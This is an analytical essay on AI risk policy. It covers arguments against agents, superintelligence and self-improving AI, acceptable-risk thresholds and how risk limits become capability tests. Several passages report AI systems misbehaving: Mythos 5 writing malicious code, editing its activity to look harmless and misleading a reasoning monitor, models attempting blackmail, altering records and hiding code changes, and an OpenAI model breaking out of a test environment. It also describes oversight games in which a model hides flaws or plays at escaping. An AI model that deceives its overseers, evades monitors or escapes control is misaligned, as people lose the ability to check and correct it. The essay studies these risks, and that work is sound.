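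If the argument is sound, it supports changing how AI is designed. Developers could still build AI that answers questions or makes predictions without pursuing long-term goals of its own. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop such systems.

### Agents that act without supervision

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face are more concerned with how much control people give up than with how well an agent plans. They rank AI systems by how much the model decides. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and whether to take another step. A fully autonomous agent can write and run new code without limits people set in advance.

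They argue that the more control people hand over, the more risks arise, because people have fewer chances to catch a mistake. An invented example shows how this adds up. If an agent makes a harmful mistake once in every 1,000 actions, the chance of at least one in 2,000 unsupervised actions is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

If a person checks each action and catches nine in ten of the harmful ones, the chance falls to about 18%. Mitchell and colleagues give a real example from 1980, when American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People found the error by comparing the warning with other systems. A person also stopped Mythos 5's malicious code in July.

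Full autonomy is fairly easy to recognise, because it depends on what the surrounding software lets a model do. A programmer can connect the same weights to a system that asks permission for every step, or to one that never asks. A ban on fully autonomous agents would therefore restrict how people use a model, but wouldn't identify a model that nobody should train. It could matter more for published weights, because the developer can't control what other people connect them to.

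Today's coding agents pose a difficulty for the argument because they already write and run their own code, often with little supervision, and millions of their actions cause no serious harm. Human approval may also protect people less than the example suggests, since someone who has to approve 2,000 actions will probably stop reading them carefully. However, the incidents of 2026 support Mitchell and colleagues' argument by showing that an agent can do harm while pursuing a harmless task, such as research on medical spending, and that nobody may notice for weeks.

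The paper's title sounds like a call for a permanent ban, but the paper argues that agents which leave people some control offer a better balance of benefit and risk. This is an argument for redesigning the system around the model. It gives little support to the claim that the model itself should never exist.

### Superintelligence built with current methods

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die, whatever its makers intended. They think this would happen even if the company never released it, because a system so much more intelligent than people would find a way out of the company's computers or persuade somebody to help it.

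Yudkowsky and Soares start with how developers train AI. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a frontier model behaves as they want, rather than writing its aims into it. Many different aims could produce the same behaviour during training, but they may lead to different behaviour when the model gets options it never had before. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet food provided energy. People later invented sweeteners that satisfy this taste with almost no calories.

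They then argue that very few of the aims a superintelligence might end up with would be best served by keeping people alive and in charge. People use resources it could put to other purposes, and they might try to switch it off or build a rival. Finally, they argue that developers can learn from mistakes with weaker systems, but would not get a second attempt after a serious mistake with a system able to defeat humanity.

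Anthropic's experience supports the first part of this. The company studied its training data without finding a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and its checks before release had not shown how severe the problem was. The incidents support the later steps much less. In its own four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. UK AISI did see Mythos 5 edit its earlier activity to look harmless, but it was also doing so to complete the exercise. Caring too much about finishing a task falls short of wanting the planet's resources, though Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that developers did not want their models to behave like this either.

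There is evidence that newer models are better aligned. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the later Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. A post on its Alignment Science Blog reports substantial progress on earlier tests in which models had resorted to blackmail, but it also describes new cases of models altering records and hiding changes to code. Developers may be removing only the faults they know how to look for. The newer models' scores are also hard to interpret because those models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

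The weakest part of the argument is the step from imperfect aims to certain extinction. If abilities grow gradually, developers can learn from many intermediate systems and use some of them to help study the next. There might be no single moment when everything has to work the first time. Yudkowsky and Soares think the difference between an AI that can't defeat humanity and one that can will matter more than that practice. Nobody has observed that transition, so evidence from today's models can't settle the question. The argument justifies concern about superintelligence, but not near-certainty that it would kill everyone.

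Nobody knows which training run would produce a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky and Soares want limits on computing power. They suggest prohibiting anyone from having more than the equivalent of eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. That would cover a huge number of models that are nowhere near superintelligence. They argue against building a superintelligence with anything resembling current methods, but don't rule out that people might one day build one safely in another way. Their argument therefore supports redesign, although that might take decades.

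### AI that builds its successors

The case against letting AI build its own successors is that safety work could fall behind. After developers build a model, they need time to test it, find and correct its faults, and check the corrections. AI might shorten the time needed to build each new model without shortening the time needed to make it safe. This would be a concern even if the first model built this way were neither hostile nor very dangerous.

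Suppose that one model takes six months to build and each successor takes 20% less time than the one before, while safety work always takes three months. The fifth model would take

6 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 2.5 months.

By then, the company would finish each model before it had finished checking the previous one, and the backlog would keep growing even if it released none of the models. Amodei believes the process has begun. He writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mostly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation, and that recursive self-improvement should go ahead "very carefully, if at all".

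The models that could be too dangerous even if never released are those that can do AI research with little or no human help. Companies automate this research a piece at a time, so it is hard to say when a model has reached that point. According to Scientific American, Anthropic reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's systems, and that its engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. Neither figure measures how fast AI research was moving, because an engineer may write eight times as much code without having better ideas. Noah Giansiracusa, who doubts Anthropic's warnings, told the magazine that such figures show that the technology is helpful, not that it has made "a great leap".

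An AI that speeds up research can also speed up safety work. If each round of safety work in the example also took 20% less time than the last, the round for the fifth model would take about 1.2 months, still half the time needed to build it, and no backlog would form. Progress could also slow down, for example because of a shortage of chips for experiments.

But people would then have to trust safety work done by AI, and the 2026 incidents give mixed evidence about whether they could. Anthropic tested whether its new AI monitors, which watch other AI, would have caught its three main incidents. The monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. Another kind, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Faster automated checking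 might not be enough if an AI can mislead its monitor without planning to.

Slowing down would give people time to improve these checks before they depended on them. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too simple to study for such problems. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models are capable enough to misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. His argument supports waiting to build AI that can replace its own makers, but not permanently banning it.

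## How much risk is too much?

Nobody can make a nuclear reactor or an airliner perfectly safe, so regulators decide how much danger to allow. They often set a risk threshold, which is a limit on the probability of a given harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that AI companies had named abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release, but did not appear to have decided what probability of harm they would accept.

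### What other industries allow

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, sorts risks into three bands. Risks in the top band are unacceptable, and those in the bottom band are broadly acceptable. A company may run a risk in the middle band only if it has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that could have major accidents, traces the three bands to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations.

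Koessler and colleagues report that, for British nuclear plants, a member of the public's risk of death per year of operation is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. HSE later extended the three bands to other industries, though not always with exactly the same limits.

A company in the middle band is under the upper limit but must still reduce the risk as far as is "reasonably practicable". HSE takes the meaning of that phrase from a court case about whether a mine's owners should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The judges held that the risk must be weighed against the measures needed to remove it. If a plant imposes a risk of 1 in 20,000 and a cheap valve would halve it, the company has to fit the valve.

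Other limits apply to failures instead of deaths. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI systems that supervise other AI systems, gives the limit for US nuclear reactors as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that damages the core. Such an accident may kill nobody if the building around the core holds the radioactive material in. The limit applies to each reactor, so a country with 100 reactors at the limit should expect one such accident per century.

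A limit on each person's risk takes no account of how many people might die together. Regulators can deal with this by drawing a curve that demands a lower probability for a larger death toll. For example, a regulator might allow accidents that kill at least 10 people once in 1,000 years, and accidents that kill at least 100 once in 10,000 years. If the regulator kept going at the same rate, the limit for a disaster that killed 800 million people would be

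(10 / 800,000,000) × (1 / 1,000) = 1 in 80 billion per year.

The universe is only about 14 billion years old, so nobody could show from experience that a technology met that limit. The curve makes sense for a chemical plant but is of little practical use for a global catastrophe.

### Do the AI forecasts exceed the British limit?

The limit for individuals is easier to apply. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress is rapid. About four and a half years remained until the end of 2030. If everyone is equally likely to be among the dead, each person's risk of dying this way is

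0.01 × 0.1 / 4.5 ≈ 0.00022 per year,

or about 2 in 10,000, which is twice the British upper limit. If progress is slow, the experts' median is 0.08%, and the same sum gives about 2 in 100,000. That is inside the middle band.

Both results are minimums because they assume that exactly a tenth of humanity dies. If the catastrophe killed everyone, each person's risk would be ten times as high, and even the slow-progress figure would exceed the limit.

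The result also depends on how likely rapid progress is. If we count only these two futures, the average risk reaches the British limit when rapid progress has about a 40% chance.

The comparison is mismatched because the forecasts cover all AI and the British limit covers one plant. If 20 models contributed equally to the rapid-progress risk, each would impose a risk of about 1 in 90,000 a year, well within the middle band. But a limit for each plant protects people mainly because few live near more than one or two plants. Everyone on Earth would be exposed to a catastrophe from any of the 20 models, so a limit for each model protects people only if it takes the risk from the others into account.

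Even in the middle band, AI developers would have to take every reasonable precaution. Anthropic did not meet that standard when it gave a hacking agent internet access by mistake.

### Risk without consent

One reason to set a strict limit on risk is that the people exposed to it never consented. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers can say no, but almost nobody outside the AI companies has had the chance to refuse the risk from advanced AI.

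Regulators sometimes give extra protection to people who can't easily protect themselves. Koessler and colleagues mention that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

Consent can't be an absolute requirement, because if each of eight billion people could veto a project, nobody could build anything that affected them all. Häggström accepts this, and cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks that anything weaker than a right to opt out should not be called "informed consent". People accept the small risks that other drivers impose on them, partly because they impose similar risks themselves and everybody gets to use the roads. With frontier AI, a few companies impose the risk on everyone else. That is a reason to set a lower limit on the risk, but it isn't enough to determine what the limit should be.

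### Jones's gamble on growth

Governments usually decide how much risk is acceptable by comparing costs and benefits. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends this for deciding how much to spend on preventing deaths. The comparison requires putting a monetary value on life. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses a typical American figure of $10 million for a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years, or $250,000 for each year of life. The average American consumes about $40,000 of goods and services a year, so by that figure a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

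Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, then asks how long people should run an AI that makes everybody richer but might kill them all. He supposes that consumption grows by 10% a year and that the risk of extinction is 1% a year, and says that he made up the risk. Running the AI for longer is worthwhile as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth,

with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. At first the left side is 1% × 6 = 6%, so people should go ahead. As they get richer, more money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the left side is then 10% too.

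How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as they get richer. Under one assumption economists use, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. People should then run the AI for 40 years, accepting a 1 in 3 chance of extinction to become 55 times richer if they survive. Under another, an extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much to someone twice as rich, and people should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

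A small change in the risk matters just as much. If the risk is 2% a year, the left side starts at 12%, and people should never switch the AI on.

Jones also calculates the largest risk worth taking if it comes all at once, when people first use the AI. He assumes that without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year and 1% of people would die each year.

| Value of an extra dollar to someone twice as rich | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite wealth at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
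|---|---|---|---|
| About a half | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| A quarter | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| An eighth | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth justifies little extra risk, because people who already have plenty gain almost nothing from more. Longer lives justify much more risk, because people can weigh the extra years directly against the chance of dying early. In this calculation, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

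The figures in the last column assume that people can't get the medical benefits in any safer way. If a narrower AI system could halve the death rate without endangering everyone, the only reason left to run the dangerous one would be faster growth, which justifies only a far smaller risk.

Jones acknowledges that he also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extended the calculation to include pauses. Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025 and found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

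### Bostrom and the cost of delay

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* drew wide attention to the dangers of AI, now emphasises the danger of going without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

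His simplest calculation gives people alive today an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, if all goes well, their risk of death would stay as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, and they could expect to live another 1,400 years. If the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately is x, building it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

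Almost all of that tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The calculation also treats 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40, but Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Finally, the calculation compares building superintelligence now only with never building it.

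When Bostrom adds the choice to wait, the acceptable risk is much lower. For example, if the risk starts at 20% and research reduces it by a tenth each year, his formula gives a wait of about eight months, until the risk is just under 19%. After that, waiting would cause more deaths than it prevented. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, which at a constant death rate means that 2.5% die each year.

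That assumption greatly overstates the harm of a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, which is less than 0.8% of humanity. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so a short delay would not take away their chance at a longer life. With 0.8% in the same formula and nothing else changed, the result is that people should wait until the risk has fallen to about 6%, which would take roughly a decade.

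The 62 million deaths a year are still a serious argument against delay. But 62 million is the most lives a year's delay could lose, since even a superintelligence would not end all deaths immediately. If that delay lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million of today's eight billion people on average, which is more than it could lose. For an ordinary frontier model, the medical benefit lost to a delay is much smaller. For a model that would bring forward by one year a cure for a disease that kills a million people annually, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000.

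Better medicine developed without superintelligence would also make waiting less harmful. If people expected a treatment within five years that slowed age-related decline by 90%, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of them would still be alive when it arrived.

Bostrom's practical advice is to develop the technology quickly, then pause for a few months or years before using it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. But the plan requires keeping a superintelligence under control throughout the pause, and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face shows that even much weaker models can get out of a test environment. Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing the work into military projects or less careful countries,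 or becoming permanent. He says his calculations don't by themselves support any particular policy.

Some critics object to much more than the details of Bostrom's position. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls it "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

### Extinction and future generations

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who are alive now. In an online version, he says he had planned to consider the question from a perspective that prioritizes avoiding extinction, but left it out to keep the paper from growing even longer. That choice matters a great deal because he had shown in 2003 that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

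Extinction differs from other disasters because nobody would be left to recover. Jones nevertheless treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. He recognises that many people disagree, and that their view could justify a stricter limit on risk.

Häggström shows how much stricter the limit on risk might be. If an AI model has a 1 in a million chance of killing all eight billion people, the average loss is 8,000 lives. Bostrom once estimated that at least 10 quadrillion people could live on Earth in the future. If their lives count as well, the average loss is 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. Almost no benefit to people alive today could justify that.

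Häggström hesitates to rely on calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss, because such reasoning soon becomes impossible to follow in daily life. People cross streets even though doing so has some minuscule chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a world war. He also thinks arguments about AI don't need to appeal to future generations, since the people alive now have enough to lose.

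In Jones's calculations, caring about the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer. But if AI also halves the death rate, caring about the future raises the acceptable risk above 90%, because future people would live longer too. That result assumes the only choice is between risky AI and no AI. If people could build safer AI 50 years later, nearly all future generations would get the same benefit without that risk.

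Some people name the risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this a person's "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%. If AI development as a whole had less than a 2% chance of causing extinction, he would not consider that risk a good enough reason to stop it. He thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers.

Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model. If every model had an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be

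0.98³⁵ ≈ 49%.

To keep the total risk from 35 models at 2%, each could add only about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700. A developer whose model adds more leaves less for the others, so companies that set their limits separately could all stay within them and still push the total above 2%.

### Calculating the chance of losing control

A limit on risk is of little use if nobody can estimate the risk. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, proposes calculating the chance that people will lose control of a superintelligence. In a paper, Engels, Tegmark and their colleagues call this probability the "Compton constant". Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the American atomic bomb project, reportedly supported the first test only because the calculated chance that it would set the atmosphere on fire was tiny. With a reliable estimate, a company or regulator could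 make a similar decision about an AI model.

Engels and colleagues took a first step by having AI models play four games in which a weaker model tries to supervise a stronger one. In one, the stronger model hides a flaw in a program and the weaker one looks for it. In another, the stronger model plays an AI that is trying to escape from the company that built it. The researchers rated the models with Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players, and estimated how often supervision would succeed against a model 400 points stronger. In chess, that gap gives the stronger player about 91% of the points. They estimated that supervision would succeed about 52% of the time in a game based on debates, and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three.

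These rates don't come close to measuring the real danger. A judge who guesses gets half of the debates right. Engels and colleagues point out that playing at escape is very different from escaping. They had also instructed the stronger models to defeat the supervision, so the results don't show how often a model would try this on its own. They hope that more realistic tests will eventually give a usable estimate. For now, they report, experts' guesses range from LeCun's negligible chance, through Amodei's 10% to 20% in 2023, to Hinton's view that losing control is the default outcome.

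Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, many of which they have seen fail. AI developers have no comparable data on the aims of a system that doesn't exist yet.

The story about Compton is also less reassuring than the name suggests. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts how Robert Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to warn Compton that an atomic bomb might set off runaway fusion in the air or the oceans. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had decided to proceed only if the chance of this was below three in a million. Later writers give different figures, with Engels and colleagues putting it at 3 in 100,000 and Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, at one in three million.

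The figure may never have existed. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists, said that Buck had misunderstood Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his later reply to another physicist who had repeated her story, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Bethe said he had found unjustified assumptions in the calculation that first raised the alarm. Three physicists also calculated that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, even under very generous assumptions about the bomb's heat. In their report, dated 1946, the year after the test, they still called further work "highly desirable".

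The first nuclear test is a better precedent for asking developers to explain why a disaster can't happen than for asking them to estimate its probability. The physicists could give such an explanation because they understood how heat and atomic nuclei behave. Nobody understands frontier models well enough to explain in a similar way why a much more capable one could not escape control. A developer that announced a 1 in 10,000 chance of that today would be reporting an opinion.

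### Who should set the limit?

AI companies know the most about their own models, but they have little incentive to set a low limit on risk. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion expects to earn $100 billion from a model with a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, so building the model is not worth it for the world. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion, and it would profit from taking the risk. Its owners may choose not to take it, but the public shouldn't have to depend on that.

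Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk limits, but they encourage companies to start experimenting with such limits. Choosing a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after spending billions on a model, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. It also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate of the model's risk, so an independent body should check the estimate, whoever sets the limit.

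Regulators have expertise and answer to elected governments, but they often hear from few members of the public. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which explains how the regulator makes decisions about risk, drew just over 150 responses in a public consultation. Many came from organisations that combined the views of several groups. Most respondents liked the approach, but 150 responses can't show what the whole country would accept. UK government guidance advises officials to take explicit steps to find out what worries the public, alongside their technical analysis. For AI, they would have to ask about more than the size of the risk, because setting a limit also means deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much safeguards may cost and what to do about uncertainty, as Koessler and colleagues point out.

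Häggström wants the public to decide, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He wrote in August 2025 that neither condition held. Even well-informed voters would have reasons to disagree. In Jones's calculations, poor people should accept more risk than rich people because extra income would improve their lives more. In Bostrom's, people who are old or seriously ill have the most to gain from moving quickly because, unlike healthy young people, they probably don't have time to wait for safer AI.

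A national vote can settle such disagreements within one country. But a catastrophe could kill people everywhere, and companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models. If those two countries set the limit by themselves, even democratically, they would be setting it for several billion people who can't vote in either. An international agreement would give more of those people a say, but governments would have to agree on one limit, even though their countries stand to gain very different amounts.

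## How can a limit on risk be turned into a test of a model?

Even if governments agreed on how much risk an AI model may add, someone would still have to work out whether a particular model exceeds that limit. Nobody can yet estimate this risk reliably, so companies and regulators mostly set limits on things that are easier to measure.

Koessler and colleagues compare risk thresholds with two other kinds of limit. A capability threshold limits what a model can do, for example how much it can help a beginner make a biological weapon. A compute threshold limits the number of operations, such as multiplications, used to train a model. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing a "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. A 2023 US executive order required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶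 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

| Threshold | Link to actual danger | Ease of measuring | When developers can check it | Use that Koessler and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Very loose | Easy | Before training | Pick out models that need a closer look |
| Capability | Closer, but still indirect | Harder, since tests can miss abilities | During and after training | Trigger extra safeguards or a pause |
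| Risk | Direct | Very hard | At any time, but only as a rough estimate | Help set the capability thresholds |

A capability threshold is only a stand-in for risk because the harm also depends on how many people want to cause it and how well others can defend themselves. Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting these thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could lead to disaster, and seldom how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, or let a company's hacking threshold permit ten times as much risk as its biology threshold without anyone choosing this.

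### An invented limit on cyberattacks

An example with invented numbers shows how a risk threshold would work. Suppose that a regulator lets each model raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack causing $10 billion of damage by at most 1 percentage point. A company estimates that its new model would add 7 points without safeguards and 0.7 points with them. But there is a 10% chance that someone steals the weights at the start of the year and removes the safeguards. The expected rise is

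0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.33 percentage points,

so the model fails, even though its safeguards prevent nine-tenths of the added risk. If *p* is the chance of theft, the model passes when

0.7 + 6.3*p* ≤ 1,

which means that *p* must be below about 5%. The company could also leave its security alone and improve the other safeguards until they cut the added risk to 0.33 points.

If the company can do neither, it might still be allowed to build the model. Suppose it never releases the model and its own use of the model causes no attacks. Theft then adds 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 points, which is under the limit, so the rule would permit development but forbid release. It would forbid development as well only if the chance of theft were above about 14%, or if the model might do this much damage from inside the company.

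The wording of such a limit matters as much as the number. If the yearly chance of such an attack is 3% without the model, a rise of 1 percentage point takes it to 4%, but a rise of 1 *percent* takes it only to 3.03%. The period the limit covers also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit companies' planning, but point out that making a biological weapon can take several years, so a one-year limit could miss it.

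A regulator also has to decide which harms to count together. With separate 1-point limits for attacks on banks, hospitals and power grids, a model could add 3 points in total. US regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, roughly the sum of the three.

The hardest choice is the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how the forum's members, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, choose one. Some compare a model with the tools already available. This is reasonable for one model, but it permits what the forum calls "risk creep". If ten companies in turn each release a model that adds 0.9 points to the risk left by the one before, all ten models pass and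 the total risk rises by 9 points.

A fixed baseline prevents this. Anthropic's first assessment of a model used what people could do in 2023 as the baseline. But a company that keeps an old baseline while its rivals don't may lose customers without making anyone safer. Several members' policies also let them relax their safeguards if a competitor has already released something similar. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then use the recklessness it expects from others to justify its own.

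### From the limit to a test

Koessler and colleagues recommend using the risk threshold to set a capability threshold. The company or regulator chooses the limit, maps how a model could cause the harm, and finds the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. The company can then test whether a model has reached that level.

In the cyberattack example, suppose that ten criminal groups attempt such an attack every year, and that each has a 0.3% chance of success without the model. The chance that at least one succeeds is

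1 − 0.997¹⁰ ≈ 3%.

Each group's chance would have to rise to about 0.4% for the total to reach 4%. So a model without safeguards reaches the limit when it makes attackers about a third more likely to succeed.

Nobody can measure a change from 0.3% to 0.4% directly, but a company could set up an easier practice attack that volunteers complete 30% of the time without the model. If volunteers complete it more than 40% of the time with the model's help, the model has crossed the threshold. Even this test would need about 350 volunteers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The company would also have to assume that help with an easy attack carries over to a hard one.

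The threshold depends heavily on the guess that there are ten groups. If there are 20, the same model adds about 1.9 points and is well over the limit. Companies are badly placed to know how many groups there are. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies know what their models can do, while governments have the intelligence about who might misuse them.

Companies have adopted nearly the same capability threshold for biological weapons. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), six members' policies all set it at roughly the point where a model could significantly help people with little scientific training obtain, make or use such a weapon, compared with the other resources they have. Anthropic assumes attackers with a basic scientific education, enough money and up to a year to work.

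All of these policies depend on a word such as "significantly", which nobody has defined precisely, so two companies could get identical test results and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using this threshold to decide when a model needs more study or safeguards, because practical obstacles may still stop an attacker who has the knowledge. Members then apply a second threshold, for residual risk, to decide whether to release the model or train it further.

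Companies look for dangerous abilities with three kinds of test, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* sets out in order of cost:

- The cheapest compares the new model's scores on standard tests with those of an older model that the company has already judged safe. This works well for a weaker model, but is little help with one that is more capable than anything before it.
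- A more demanding test looks for particular skills whose absence usually stops an attacker. If beginners tend to fail in the laboratory, for instance, the company checks whether the model can guide them through laboratory work.
- The most expensive simulates a large part of an attack and compares people who have the model with people who don't, as in the practice cyberattack.

Raman and colleagues, researchers at Berkeley, recommend setting all such thresholds with a margin of safety, because estimates of the risk and the safeguards are so uncertain. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds soon. They also object that companies' lists of dangerous abilities leave out harms that build up gradually. One of their three case studies is AI-generated misinformation, which can reduce trust without any single model crossing a threshold. This harm is important but hard to prevent by refusing to build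 one especially capable model, since much weaker models can write false news stories.

### Compute is becoming a worse guide

Compute has a great advantage over the other measures because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. For years, compute was also a reasonable guide to a model's ability, because most of the gains came from training larger models on more data.

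That has become less true. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in abilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so Anthropic would not have had to report them under the old US order. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, passes on a clarification that this figure includes the later stages of training. The figure covers only "most" of the models, so Anthropic's largest may have used more.

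A fixed compute threshold allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A dangerous model that needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁶ next year and about 3 × 10²⁵ the year after, far below the old American threshold of 10²⁶. Meanwhile, as budgets grow, many ordinary models will exceed that threshold. The Epoch AI report *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 notable models would have exceeded 10²⁶ operations by 2026, and over 200 by 2030. The same threshold could therefore cover scores of harmless models and still miss a dangerous one.

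Compute thresholds can still serve as a first filter if regulators keep revising them. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so limiting a company's total compute might slow the company down even if regulators can learn little about a single model from the compute used for it.

### Measuring ability more directly

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants AI companies to agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and to cross each limit only after people have become better at understanding and monitoring AI.

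Pretraining loss measures how badly a model, before any post-training, predicts text it has never seen. Researchers also express it as perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity. To predict text well, a model has to learn grammar, facts and some reasoning, so a lower loss usually goes with greater general ability. Loss can also still distinguish between models that get every answer right on an exam.

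Loss is hard to compare between companies, though, because their models cut text into pieces of different lengths. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 2 on a long word. The model that reads the word as one piece has a loss of 2 per piece, and the model that splits it in half has a loss of 1 per piece. Anthropic's models use more pieces per word than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), so they would look closer to any shared limit. An outside body could solve most of this problem by measuring every model on the same text and counting loss per letter.

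A company could also cheat. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. Its measured perplexity would be infinite, because it would give zero probability to many words that do occur, but it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, though perhaps not a subtler one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover would still support Pachocki's limit as a baseline that others could improve.

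Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which now produces much of a model's ability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his paper, reproduces figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

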